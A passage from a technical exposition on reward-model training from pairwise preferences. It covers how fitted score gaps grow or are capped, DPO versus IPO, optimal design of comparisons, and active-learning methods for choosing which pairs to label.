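A pair's gradient weight measures how hard its label pushes the two scores apart. It equals σ(−Δ), where Δ is now the fitted gap. A new reward model scores most responses about equally, so the weight starts near one half for every pair, including the spelling pair, the chicken pair and a pair with a true gap of 10 logits. The weight falls as the fitted gap grows, to 0.018 at 4 logits and 0.0003 at 8.

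If nothing else affects the pair, the fitted gap grows at a rate proportional to σ(−Δ). Starting from zero, the solution is

e^Δ + Δ = 1 + t,

where one unit of t is the time in which a constant push of 1 would widen the gap by one logit. The gap reaches 2 logits at t = 8, 4 logits at t = 58, 6 logits at t = 408 and 8 logits at t = 2,988. After the first few units, Δ is close to ln t, so each further logit takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

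Labels from many raters barely change the early part of this curve. With a preference probability p, the average push is p − σ(Δ), which falls to zero when the fitted gap Δ equals the true one. If two pairs have true gaps of 4 and 8 logits, the first pair's fitted gap is already 1.9 logits when the second pair's reaches 2.0. If training stops there, the model gives the two pairs almost the same gap, even with unlimited labels on both.

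Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove a general version of the logarithmic growth. They study linear models and assume separable data, meaning that some setting of the weights gets every training example right. A reward model fits their description if only its last layer is training. The input for each pair is then the difference between the two responses' features, and the output is the fitted gap. Their theorem gives the weights after t steps of gradient descent as

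w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder that grows much more slowly,

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a gap of at least 1.

Each pair's fitted gap therefore approaches ln t times a constant. The constant is 1 for the pairs that are hardest to separate and can be larger for the rest. The features of the training pairs determine the constant, so the true gaps affect it only to the extent that the features reflect them. Even after very long training, one pair's fitted gap may be twice another's because of how the network represents the responses, regardless of what raters think of them.

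The theorem covers gradient descent on the whole dataset with a small fixed step. Soudry and colleagues demonstrated a case in which Adam, a common optimizer for language models, produced different weights. Their result that no finite weights minimize the loss also applies to the loss based on the Thurstone model. With that loss, the push fades faster because the normal curve has thinner tails, and the gap eventually grows only with the square root of the logarithm of time.

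Soudry and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a full neural network that classified small photographs. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the training data, the size of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The network classified more images correctly, but it was much more confident in its mistakes.

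They therefore advise developers to decide when to stop training by the error rate on held-out data instead of the loss. This makes sense for a classifier that only has to name the right class, but it is riskier for a reward model, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Picking the most accurate version of a reward model does nothing to prevent score gaps that are much too large.

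### What stops the growth

Early stopping shortens the training time t directly. Halving the number of training steps lowers a gap in the logarithmic phase by about 0.7 logits. This reduces accuracy little if the responses are already in the right order, so a developer might not notice the effect on gap sizes.

Weight decay adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, where λ is a number the developer chooses. Suppose n unanimous labels all concern the same difference in features, and let z be the length of that difference. The growth stops where the push from the labels balances the penalty:

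σ(−Δ) = Δ/K, with K = nz²/λ.

The solution is 1.6 logits for K = 10, 3.4 for 100, 5.2 for 1,000 and 7.2 for 10,000. The true gap does not appear in the equation. A developer who weakens the penalty by a factor of 100 could raise a fitted gap from 3.4 to 7.2 logits without collecting any new labels. The penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, so it serves the same purpose as Linacre's imaginary basketball games.

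The size of the features matters in the same way. Doubling z multiplies K by four and, before any penalty has much effect, makes the gap grow four times as fast. Two responses that differ in length, tone and layout may be far apart in the network's features, while two answers about chicken that differ in one number may be close together. The second pair would then get a smaller fitted gap at first, however strongly raters felt about it. This is only a tendency, because training the lower layers can move those features apart.

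Much of the rest of the gap comes from other pairs in the dataset. Suppose thousands of pairs include one answer with a wrong temperature, and that answer loses in 95% of them. If the network recognizes wrong temperatures as a common feature, it will learn a gap of about 2.9 logits for that feature and apply it to the chicken pair, even if every rater of that pair picked A. But if the network treats dangerous temperatures and harmless one-degree errors as the same feature, it will give both a gap between the ones they would get separately.

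### How random label errors cap the gap

Raters sometimes click the wrong button or answer without reading. Let ε be the label error rate, the share of judgments that raters make at random. Half of those random judgments still go to the better response, so the probability of a label for A becomes

P = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε/2.

As the true gap grows, P approaches 1 − ε/2 instead of 1. With an error rate of 2%, P can't exceed 0.99. A Bradley–Terry model that doesn't account for the errors then won't fit a gap above 4.6 logits, provided there are enough labels and nothing distinguishes the mistaken ones. With an error rate of 10%, the limits are 0.95 and 2.94 logits.

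| True gap (logits) | Fitted gap, 2% error rate | Fitted gap, 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 3.56 | 2.65 |
| 6 | 4.38 | 2.90 |
| 8 | 4.56 | 2.94 |
| Infinite | 4.60 | 2.94 |

Small gaps change little when fitted, but large ones become hard to tell apart. At an error rate of 10%, true gaps of 4 and 8 logits produce fitted gaps only 0.3 logits apart.

A few mistaken labels can cap the score gap because, when the gap is wide, each has a much larger gradient weight than a correct label. At a fitted gap of 4.6 logits, a label for A pushes the gap up with a weight of 0.01, while a label for B pushes it down with a weight of 0.99, so one mistaken label cancels 99 correct ones. Label smoothing deliberately creates a similar cap by training the model as if each label had a small chance of being wrong.

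A developer who knows the error rate can put the formula for P into the loss and remove the cap, but the corrected gap is extremely sensitive to the assumed rate. Suppose 98.9% of a very large number of labels favour A. The true gap is 4.5 logits if raters make no errors, 5.1 if their error rate is 1%, 6.9 if it is 2%, and infinite if it is 2.2%. Few developers could measure their raters' error rate to within a fifth of a percentage point, and the rate probably varies between pairs.

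### What inflates fitted gaps

Label errors cap the score gap only if the network can't memorize individual mistakes, and a large network often can. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) considers linear models with more input dimensions than training examples, where infinitely many weight directions may label all the training data correctly, though only some of them generalize well. A reward model with this much freedom can fit a mislabelled pair with a large gap in the wrong direction while the gaps of correctly labelled pairs keep growing. Long training therefore inflates the fitted gaps even when the raters are careless.

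Maximum-likelihood estimates of logits also tend to be too far from zero when data are limited. Suppose the true gap is 2 logits and a developer collects 100 labels, of which about 88 should favour A. Four extra votes for A by chance would raise the estimate by 0.45 logits, while four fewer would lower it by only 0.33. Because overestimates are larger than underestimates, the estimate is too high on average, by just 0.04 logits for one pair with 100 labels but by more when a model estimates many weights from few comparisons. This bias may partly explain the wide spread of the early basketball ratings in Linacre's first treatment, although that treatment also had its own arbitrary effect on unbeaten teams.

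Both shrinkage and inflation seem to occur in published reward models. Pukdee and colleagues trained a linear layer on frozen features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of four preference datasets, using 10,000 pairs from each. The learned margins were between 8.8 and 11.3. If true gaps were typically that large in logits, fewer than one rater in 6,000 would disagree with the model about a typical pair. Yet the four models put only 74% to 82% of test pairs in the right order. The margins therefore look inflated, although part of the shortfall could come from the test, because a different reward model labeled the test pairs and some of the training sets covered other kinds of prompt.

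The reward models in *Diverging Preferences*, by contrast, gave the favoured response an average probability of 0.75 on pairs where raters agreed, which corresponds to about 1.1 logits. The comparison is rough because the datasets and training methods differ. Still, the raters' preferences are unlikely to have been eight to ten times as strong in one case as in the other, so training choices probably account for much of the difference.

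### Deterministic preferences in DPO

Infinite score gaps matter more when the language model is trained directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) make this argument against DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

In both RLHF and DPO, a penalty of strength τ keeps the language model close to the starting model. For two responses to the same prompt, the optimal model multiplies the starting odds of the higher-reward response by e^(Δ/τ), where Δ is the reward gap. With τ = 1, a gap of 2 logits multiplies the odds by 7.4. As raters' preferences approach certainty, the Bradley–Terry gap grows without limit and the penalty has less effect. If raters always prefer response A to response B, the gap is infinite, and the optimal model never produces B, however strong the penalty.

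Scarce data make this worse. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair where 80% of raters prefer A. With three labels, there is a 51% chance that all favour A, in which case the best fit sets the probability of preferring B to zero. With one label per pair, every preference in the dataset looks certain. The researchers also object to rewarding logits, because on that scale an increase in preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as an increase from 0.50 to 0.91.

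RLHF uses the same Bradley–Terry loss, so in theory it has the same flaw. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularize the reward model during training, so it underfits and its score gaps stay finite, which keeps the final language model close to the starting one. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection, although developers can still stop its training early. The explanation is plausible given how slowly fitted gaps grow, but the paper's experiments don't test it because they compare only DPO and the proposed alternative. The underfitting that prevents false certainty also shrinks the gap just as much when raters have good reason to be unanimous.

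Identity preference optimization (IPO) is an alternative to DPO. For each labelled pair, it takes the log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, subtracts the starting model's value, and trains the difference towards a fixed target of 1/(2τ). If the difference exceeds the target, the loss pulls it back. When two responses start out equally likely and the label always favours A, IPO gives A a probability of 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. DPO would give A a probability of 1 in both cases.

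In a small experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained DPO and IPO on three possible responses, with one label per pair and all the labels consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO had moved essentially all the probability to the top response at every penalty strength, while IPO stayed near the starting model when the penalty was strong. This confirms the mathematics in a setting where nothing else limits the score gap. The experiment can't show how close a language model would get to the same extreme when trained for a few passes over varied prompts.

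IPO also leaves some freedom that its penalty was supposed to remove. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability moves from its starting value. Both could fall sharply, for example, while the ratio stayed on target. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) instead train several DPO-style models on separate parts of the data and combine them pessimistically, favouring responses on which the models agree.

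IPO's fixed target makes it poor at measuring large gaps. If a share p of many labels on a pair favours A, IPO's loss is lowest when the difference in log ratios is (2p − 1)/(2τ). When p rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the Bradley–Terry gap doubles, but the IPO difference increases by only 2%. IPO therefore avoids infinite gaps, but it gives very lopsided pairs nearly the same gap.

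## Which pairs best reveal the size of a large gap

Labels on a very lopsided pair barely constrain the size of its gap, so a reward model has to learn that size mostly from other pairs with related features. Those pairs differ greatly in how much they help, and moderately lopsided ones help the most.

### The information matrix

Suppose that a response's score is a weighted sum of its features. In a neural reward model, the features are the numbers that reach the last layer, and the weights are those of that layer. For pair i, let d_i be the list of A's features minus B's, and let p_i be the preference probability. A label for A pushes the weights along d_i in proportion to 1 − p_i, and a label for B pushes them the opposite way in proportion to p_i. Averaging the squared push, as in the case of a single gap, gives the information matrix that Shen and colleagues use:

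I = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ

The outer product d_i d_iᵀ is a square table of the products of every two entries of d_i. If the features of two responses differ by c, the variance of their estimated gap is about cᵀI⁻¹c, where I is the whole information matrix. This holds even for responses that nobody has compared.

A pair needs both factors to be useful. If a rater compares two copies of the same answer, the choice is a coin toss and p(1 − p) takes its highest value, 0.25. But d is zero, so the label provides no information about the weights. Two answers that differ by one comma are almost as useless. Comparing an item with itself also scores lowest on the measure of information gain in the Stanford slides. Near-tied pairs are therefore informative only when the responses differ substantially and their strengths and weaknesses cancel out.

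### The best gap for learning scale

The two factors usually work against each other, because responses that differ more in their features also tend to have a larger gap. The simplest case has one feature x and one unknown slope β, so that the score is βx. A pair that differs by d in the feature has a gap of z = βd, and the information in one label about the slope is

d²p(1 − p) = z²p(1 − p)/β².

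The slope is the same for every pair, so the best pair has the largest z²p(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives z × tanh(z/2) = 2, so z ≈ 2.40 logits. At that value, the preference probability is 0.917, so about one rater in twelve picks the worse response.

| Gap z (logits) | Preference probability | z²p(1 − p) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.0025 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.059 | 13% |
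| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 45% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.420 | 96% |
| 2.40 | 0.917 | 0.439 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.283 | 64% |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.089 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.99966 | 0.021 | 5% |

The peak is broad, and any gap between about 1.1 and 4.5 logits (preference probabilities from 75% to 99%) gives at least half the maximum information. Outside that range the information falls quickly, and a pair with a gap of 8 logits gives about as much as one with a gap of 0.3. Under the Thurstone model the best gap is 1.58 standard deviations, where 94% of raters agree.

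The same optimum applies to a reward with many features when a developer knows the relative sizes of all the weights but not the common factor that multiplies them. If that factor is measured as a proportion of its true value, one label's information about it is again z²p(1 − p). A pair with exactly equal rewards therefore provides no information about the factor, even if the two responses are very different, because doubling every weight would leave the gap at zero.

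Evenly matched pairs can still help by showing how much one feature is worth in terms of another. In an invented example, a safe cooking temperature is worth 8 logits and each practical tip is worth 1. If a developer compares answers that differ only in safety, the estimated safety weight has a variance of 2,983/n after n labels. The developer could instead compare a safe answer that has no tips with an unsafe one that has eight, which shows that safety is worth eight tips, and compare answers that differ by two tips, which shows that a tip is worth one logit. With about one label in seven on the evenly matched pairs, the variance is 206/n, so this method needs about one-fourteenth as many labels for the same precision. It assumes that each tip adds the same amount, which is doubtful when many raters would reject a dangerous answer no matter how many tips came with it.

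### D-optimal design

Statisticians were studying such choices, which they call optimal experimental design, long before language models existed. A D-optimal design uses the pairs that maximize the determinant of the information matrix, which minimizes the volume of the region of weights that remain plausible after labeling. The Stanford slides also list A-optimal designs, which minimize the average variance of the weights, and E-optimal designs, which improve the precision of the worst-estimated combination of weights.

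If V is the current covariance matrix of the weights, one more label on a pair with feature difference d raises the log-determinant by

log(1 + p(1 − p) × dᵀVd).

The term dᵀVd is the current variance of that pair's gap. The formula therefore favours pairs whose gap is still uncertain and whose label is hard to predict even when the gap is known. Suppose one pair has a gap of 8 logits and a variance of 4, while another has a gap of 2 logits and a variance of 1. Labelling the first pair raises the log-determinant by 0.0013, and labelling the second raises it by 0.10, about 75 times as much.

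Numerical ratings would lead to a different design. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) explains that in ordinary linear regression on one variable, a D-optimal design puts half the observations at each end of the available range. With two-way outcomes and a logistic curve, the best points lie inside the range if it is wide enough. For a model with a slope and a constant term, *The Statistical Compass* (2026) places them at −1.54 and 1.54 logits, where the probabilities are 0.176 and 0.824. In a comparison, the constant term could represent a habit of favouring whichever response appears first. The best gap is smaller than the 2.40 logits for a model with only a slope, because the determinant that a D-optimal design maximizes contains p(1 − p) twice but z² only once when there are two unknowns.

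Much of the work on paired comparisons avoids the logistic curve by assuming indifference, meaning that every pair is tied. *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) notes that this assumption makes the Bradley–Terry information matrix the same as the one for numerical judgments. The assumption is reasonable for pairs that are nearly tied. For a gap of 8 logits, it implies that four labels are enough for a standard error of one logit, but 2,983 are needed.

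Without that assumption, the best design depends on the gaps that the developer wants to measure. *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model* (Graßhoff and Schwabe, 2008) shows that the structure of the best design changes substantially with the true scores. With three evenly spaced responses, for example, a D-optimal design gives each pair a third of the labels when all three are tied. As the responses move apart, the outer pair gets fewer labels, and it gets none once neighbours are more than 1.06 logits apart. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) proves that if a design with the fewest possible pairs is D-optimal, its pairs always form a path that links the responses in a single chain. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) also represents larger designs as graphs, with a missing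 edge for each pair that gets no labels.

Wrong guesses about the true scores can make labels less informative, especially guesses that are too low. Suppose a developer picks pairs expected to have gaps of 2.40 logits. If the true scale is twice what the developer assumed, each label provides 42% of the maximum information about scale, and if it is half, 58%. If the true scale is four times what the developer assumed, each label provides only 1.4%, compared with 19% if it is a quarter. Graßhoff and Schwabe suggest maximin efficient designs, which protect against the least favourable scores and perform well over all settings. For a reward model, spreading labels over pairs with a range of expected gaps would serve a similar purpose.

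### Measuring a large gap in steps

Suppose a developer wants to measure a gap of 8 logits between two responses and has n labels. Using all the labels to compare the two directly gives a variance of 2,983/n. The developer could instead find three intermediate responses that divide the gap into four steps of 2 logits, and compare only neighbours. Each step gets n/4 labels and has a variance of about 38/n. The total gap is the sum of the steps, and their errors are independent, so the variances add up to about 152/n.

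With k equal steps, the variance is k²(e^(8/k) + 2 + e^(−8/k))/n. One factor of k comes from adding up the errors of k steps, and the other comes from giving each step only 1/k of the labels.

| Steps | Gap per step (logits) | Preference probability per step | Variance of the total × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.99966 | 2,983 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 226 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 0.935 | 148 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.881 | 152 |
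| 8 | 1 | 0.731 | 326 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 1,089 |
| 80 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 25,664 |

Three steps of 2.67 logits each are best. If the number of steps didn't have to be whole, the best step size would be the 2.40 logits found above, because the variance of the total is 8² / (n × z²p(1 − p)), where z is now the size of a step. A thousand labels would give a standard error of 1.7 logits with a direct comparison, 0.39 with four steps and 5.1 with eighty. Near-tied pairs are therefore the worst choice in the table, even though each label on them measures its own small gap most precisely. Steps smaller than about 0.3 logits give a larger standard error than a direct comparison.

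A ladder that compares each of two responses with a third in the middle measures the gap between them better than direct comparison only if that gap exceeds 3.3 logits.

Adding variances along a chain is the simplest case of a more general rule. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) treats each compared pair as an electrical resistor with resistance 1/(m × p(1 − p)), where m is the number of labels on the pair. The lower bound on the variance of any gap is the effective resistance between the two responses, meaning the resistance of the whole network measured from one to the other. Resistances add along a chain, and parallel routes lower the total.

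By the resistor analogy, direct labels add little to a good ladder. A four-step ladder with 1,000 labels in total estimates the gap with a standard error of 0.39 logits. Another 1,000 labels comparing the two ends directly would reduce that to 0.38, while spreading them over the ladder would reduce it to 0.28.

Chen proves that with enough data, the error of maximum likelihood is within a factor of e^(g/2) of the lower bound, apart from logarithmic terms and smaller residual errors. Here g is the largest gap in logits between compared neighbours, so the factor is 2.7 for steps of 2 logits and 55 for a direct comparison at 8. The range of scores over the whole network doesn't affect this factor. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) covers much more irregular patterns of comparison, but assumes a bounded range of scores. Its bound has a second term that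 depends on how well connected the whole network is, so a good chain between two responses doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate if other parts of the network are poorly connected.

A real dataset could have many responses at each level of quality instead of a single chain. Chen considers n items in a line, each compared only with items up to r places away. If r is at least of the order of √n, the gap between distant items is nearly as easy to measure as the gap between close ones, because many parallel chains of comparisons connect them. For 10,000 responses, that means comparing each with roughly a hundred neighbours on either side.

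Ladders of intermediate comparisons help only because a choice between two responses carries so little information when the gap is large. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) models people who report the strength of each preference as a number, with the same amount of noise for every pair. Under that model, if the same total number of judgments were split evenly across a four-step ladder, each step would have four times the variance of a direct comparison, and the estimate of the whole gap would have 16 times the variance.

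### What the ladder assumes

A ladder requires intermediate responses, which some questions hardly allow. There is no obvious halfway point, for example, between a program that works and one that deletes the user's files. For the chicken question, a developer could write answers that give 68, 62 and 56 °C, between the safe 74 °C and the dangerous 50 °C. But raters may not see four equal steps. If they regard everything below 70 °C as unsafe, the step from 74 to 68 might be 5 logits and the others 1 logit each. With equal numbers of labels on each step, the variance would then be 663/n, more than four times that of the even ladder.

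Raters must also judge every step on the same scale. Suppose 88% of raters prefer the better response at each of the four steps, but the dissenters are always the same 12%, who consistently favor the opposite quality. Those people will also prefer the worst response to the best one. A direct comparison of the best and worst responses would then give 88%, or 2 logits, while adding up the four steps would give 8 logits. Collecting more labels on the steps would reduce the noise in the 8-logit estimate without correcting the error.

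A few direct labels can expose this mistake. Suppose 50 labels compare the two ends of the ladder directly. If the true gap is 8 logits, almost certainly all 50 will favour the better response. If it is 2 logits, about six will favour the worse one, and the chance that none do is only 0.2%. Lopsided comparisons are therefore useful for checking a ladder, even though they measure the size of the gap badly.

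Small errors in the steps also add up when they share a cause. If raters reward length and each better response on the ladder is also longer, every step may be 0.25 logits too large. Over four steps, the total would then be one logit too large, and collecting more labels would not correct it.

The ladder is also less sensitive to label errors and to the choice of curve. A label error rate of 2% caps a direct comparison at 4.6 logits, but it shrinks each 2-logit step of the ladder only to 1.93, for a total of 7.7. At an error rate of 10%, the ladder gives 6.7 logits and the direct comparison 2.9. Four steps at 88% add up to 8.0 logits under the Bradley–Terry model and to 4.7 standard deviations under the Thurstone model, which is also 8.0 logits after the usual conversion.

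If each response appears in only one comparison, no chain of comparisons links the two ends of a large gap, but a reward model can approximate one using features that responses share. Suppose a gap of 8 logits comes from four independent flaws worth 2 logits each. Pairs that differ in only one of these flaws then act as the four steps. Placing these steps on a single scale assumes that the flaws' effects add up, so that a wrong temperature lowers the reward as much in a rude answer as in a polite one.

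### Connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of whether training pairs can support such indirect inference, which they call connectivity. It considers every two reward functions f and g that the model could represent:

connectivity = the smallest value of [average squared difference between f's gaps and g's gaps on training pairs] / [variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt]

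If connectivity is low, two reward functions can agree closely on every training pair and still disagree about the responses in the test. When each response has its own free score, connectivity is proportional to the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, a standard measure of how well connected a network is. For a linear reward, it depends on the average outer product of the feature differences. This is the information matrix without p(1 − p), so connectivity doesn't penalize lopsided pairs. The penalty enters the paper's error bound through a separate constant, equal to p(1 − p) at the largest gap the model could represent. If scores can range from −1 to 1, the constant is 0.105. If they can range from −4 to 4, it is 0.000335, which makes the bound 313 times looser.

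The researchers tested the measure on artificial data with 16 items, whose true scores came from a small neural network. They drew the rejected response in each pair with probability proportional to e^(αr), where r is the true score, and varied α from −16 to 16. Negative α favors low-scoring rejected responses, which they call "easy negatives", and positive α favors high-scoring ones, which they call "hard negatives".

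| α | −16 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 0.03 | 0.96 | 3.33 | 3.97 | 3.28 | 2.06 | 0.49 | 0.006 |

Connectivity peaked at α = −0.5 and fell towards zero at both extremes. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. The connectivity estimates at the extremes are noisy, with a relative standard deviation of 96% at α = −16, but they are so small that the noise doesn't change the pattern.

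Keeping the true scores the same throughout meant drawing the preferred response with probability proportional to e^((α + 1)r). Both responses therefore usually come from the bottom of the scale at α = −16 and from the top at α = 16, and many of the pairs at either extreme have small gaps. The model does badly there because its training data includes few responses from the rest of the scale, and almost nothing connects the best responses to the worst. The experiment doesn't test whether lopsided pairs teach badly, so the left side of the table isn't evidence that they do.

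A further experiment multiplied all the true scores by a constant. When the constant was large, choosing the rejected responses to maximize connectivity gave higher accuracy than choosing them uniformly. When it was small, better connectivity didn't help, because the gaps between scores were too small to learn from the available data.

Pukdee and colleagues also report connectivity to the test set for the four reward models trained on real preference data. The training sets were HH; PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset; SHP, which comes from Reddit votes; and UltraFeedback, a general dataset with AI labels. All four models were tested on the same UltraFeedback pairs.

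| Training dataset | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good accuracy requires both large margins and high connectivity. SHP yields higher accuracy than HH and PKU-SafeRLHF despite its smaller margin, which fits the importance of connectivity. However, PKU-SafeRLHF yields slightly higher accuracy than HH with only a quarter of its connectivity. UltraFeedback yields the best accuracy, with a larger margin than SHP but lower connectivity. It also benefits from being tested on its own kind of prompt, and four datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

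The connectivity figures are surprisingly low. Connectivity is by definition 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, but the UltraFeedback model scores only 0.0009 on UltraFeedback test pairs. The measure takes the worst case among thousands of feature directions, so chance differences between two samples probably lower it a great deal. It may be better for comparing datasets than for judging whether one dataset is good enough.

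### Why large gaps can still make learning easier

Pukdee and colleagues find that larger true gaps make a reward easier to learn, but they measure learning by accuracy, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. Large gaps can still be hard to measure, because the order is right whenever the error in a gap is smaller than the gap itself. If the true gap is 8 logits, a fitted gap of 3 logits counts as correct, and so does an infinite one. Measuring the same gap to within 1 logit requires an error eight times smaller than ordering the pair correctly does.

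Their main experiment on gap size also has no very lopsided pairs. The true scores lie between −1 and 1, so no gap exceeds 2 logits and no preference probability exceeds 0.88. In this range, z²p(1 − p) rises with the gap, so a larger gap improves the relative precision of the estimated size and also makes the order easier to determine. Beyond 2.40 logits, the order keeps getting easier to determine, but the relative precision of the size falls.

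The experiment compared the original scores with evenly spaced scores that kept the 16 responses in the same order. The evenly spaced scores were easier to learn, especially from small samples, and the advantage was greatest on the pairs with the smallest gaps. Even spacing raises the smallest gap to 0.125 logits. Pairs with very small gaps take many labels to order, so most of the improvement came from widening those gaps.

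Developers should therefore worry most about pairs with very small gaps if they want the reward model to rank responses in the right order, and also about pairs with very large gaps if they want it to estimate the sizes of the gaps correctly.

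## Methods that choose which pairs to label

Choosing an efficient set of comparisons requires a rough estimate of the reward gap between the responses in each pair, but developers can't estimate those gaps until raters have labelled some pairs. In active learning, a developer trains a reward model on a few labels, uses its estimates to choose the next pairs, retrains it on the new labels, and repeats.

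### The active-learning loop

Each round has the same steps:

1. The developer draws some prompts and collects several responses to each.
2. The current reward model scores the responses, which gives every candidate pair a fitted gap.
3. A scoring rule turns the fitted gap, and sometimes the features of the two responses, into a value for the pair.
4. Raters label the pairs with the highest values.
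5. The developer adds the labels to the dataset and retrains the reward model.

These methods choose pairs before they are labeled, so their scoring rules can use only the model's predictions, unlike filters for pairs that already have scores.

A small invented pool shows how much the rules differ. Suppose the score of an answer about chicken depends on whether its temperature is safe and on how many practical tips it gives. After some early labels, the model puts a safe temperature at 4 logits, with a standard error of 2, and each tip at 1 logit, with a standard error of 0.5. The errors are independent. Four pairs are available:

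- **Near-copies:** two answers that differ by a few words, which the model treats as a tenth of a tip.
- **Extra tips:** two safe answers, one of which has two more tips.
- **Trade-off:** a safe answer without tips against an unsafe one with three.
- **Extreme:** a safe answer with four tips against an unsafe one without any.

| Pair | Fitted gap (logits) | Variance of the gap | Entropy (bits) | Determinant value | BALD (bits) |
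|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.998 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| Extra tips | 2 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Trade-off | 1 | 6.25 | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| Extreme | 8 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

**Entropy selection** converts each fitted gap into a predicted preference probability and selects the pairs with probabilities closest to one half. Here it selects the near-copies, even though labeling them would teach the model almost nothing. The rule ignores features, so it doesn't distinguish near-copies from answers that are evenly matched but different.

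**Largest-difference selection** picks the pair with the largest gap in fitted reward, so raters will probably confirm what the model already predicts. Shen and colleagues note that this approach is better suited to finding good examples than to learning to classify, and that developers may want it because they care most about high-reward responses.

**Determinant selection** applies the D-optimal criterion, using the model's predictions in place of the true preference probabilities. For a single new label, it picks the pair with the highest p(1 − p) times the variance of its gap. That is the trade-off pair, whose label is hard to predict and whose features differ a lot. A simpler version leaves out p(1 − p) and uses only the features, so it would select the extreme pair, whose gap has the largest variance.

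**BALD**, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, applies the Stanford slides' measure of information gain to the model's weights. It also selects the trade-off pair. Determinant selection treats the fitted gap of 8 logits as exact and rates the extreme pair about 460 times lower than the trade-off pair. BALD rates it only about 12 times lower, because with a standard error of 2.8 logits the gap could easily be 3 or 4, in which case a label would be informative. However, BALD needs a model that produces a distribution of plausible weights. If that distribution is normal, minimizing its entropy is the same as maximizing the determinant.

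Neither BALD nor determinant selection is designed specifically to reduce uncertainty about large gaps. The trade-off pair measures the value of safety minus three tips, while the 8-logit gap is the value of safety plus four tips. One label on the trade-off pair would lower the variance of the 8-logit gap from 8 to about 7.9, while one label on the extra-tips pair would lower it to about 7.6.

Developers normally label pairs in batches, and a rule that scores each pair separately may fill a batch with copies of the same comparison. The determinant of a whole batch accounts for this, since a second label on the same kind of pair adds less to it than the first. Checking every way of choosing 500 pairs from 20,000 is infeasible, so Shen and colleagues start as if raters had labelled the entire pool, calculate how much the determinant would fall if each pair counted slightly less, and keep the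 pairs with the largest effect. BatchBALD, a version of BALD, also scores a batch jointly.

### A comparison of eight methods

In 2025, Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods, including entropy, largest-difference and determinant selection, a determinant rule that also counts information from earlier labels, the features-only version, and BatchBALD. They also tried coreset selection, which looks for a small set of pairs that would train nearly the same model as the full pool.

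The experiments used three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets. A stronger reward model supplied the labels instead of human raters. The reward model being trained was a small network with three hidden layers, which received fixed numerical representations of the prompts and responses. In each round the researchers drew 500 of 40,000 training prompts, each with ten responses. They gave every method 20,000 candidate pairs to choose from and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

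They then scored 500 responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. They measured the rank correlation within each prompt between the learned model's scores and the stronger reward model's scores. They also measured the best-of-500 reward, which is the stronger model's score for the response that the learned model ranked first.

Both determinant rules did better than the other methods on both measures, and their results varied less from run to run. The other methods were often unstable. The determinant rules also improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining, while the other methods showed no clear trend. Retraining on 10,000 labels took a few minutes, so frequent retraining takes little time compared with human labelling. Doubling the number of prompts per round or the width of the network changed little.

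A two-dimensional toy problem suggests why. Entropy selection compared points with similar rewards, much as random selection did. Largest-difference selection compared a few extreme points with many others. The determinant rule spread its choices widely and often compared many points with the same one, which puts those points on a common scale.

Another experiment allowed pairs of responses to different prompts. Most methods then needed fewer labels, and entropy selection gained the most. This is probably because responses to the same prompt with nearly equal scores are often nearly identical, while responses to different prompts can have nearly equal scores but very different features, so comparing them is informative. Comparisons across prompts also fix the constant offset in each prompt's scores, which ordinary preference data leave undetermined.

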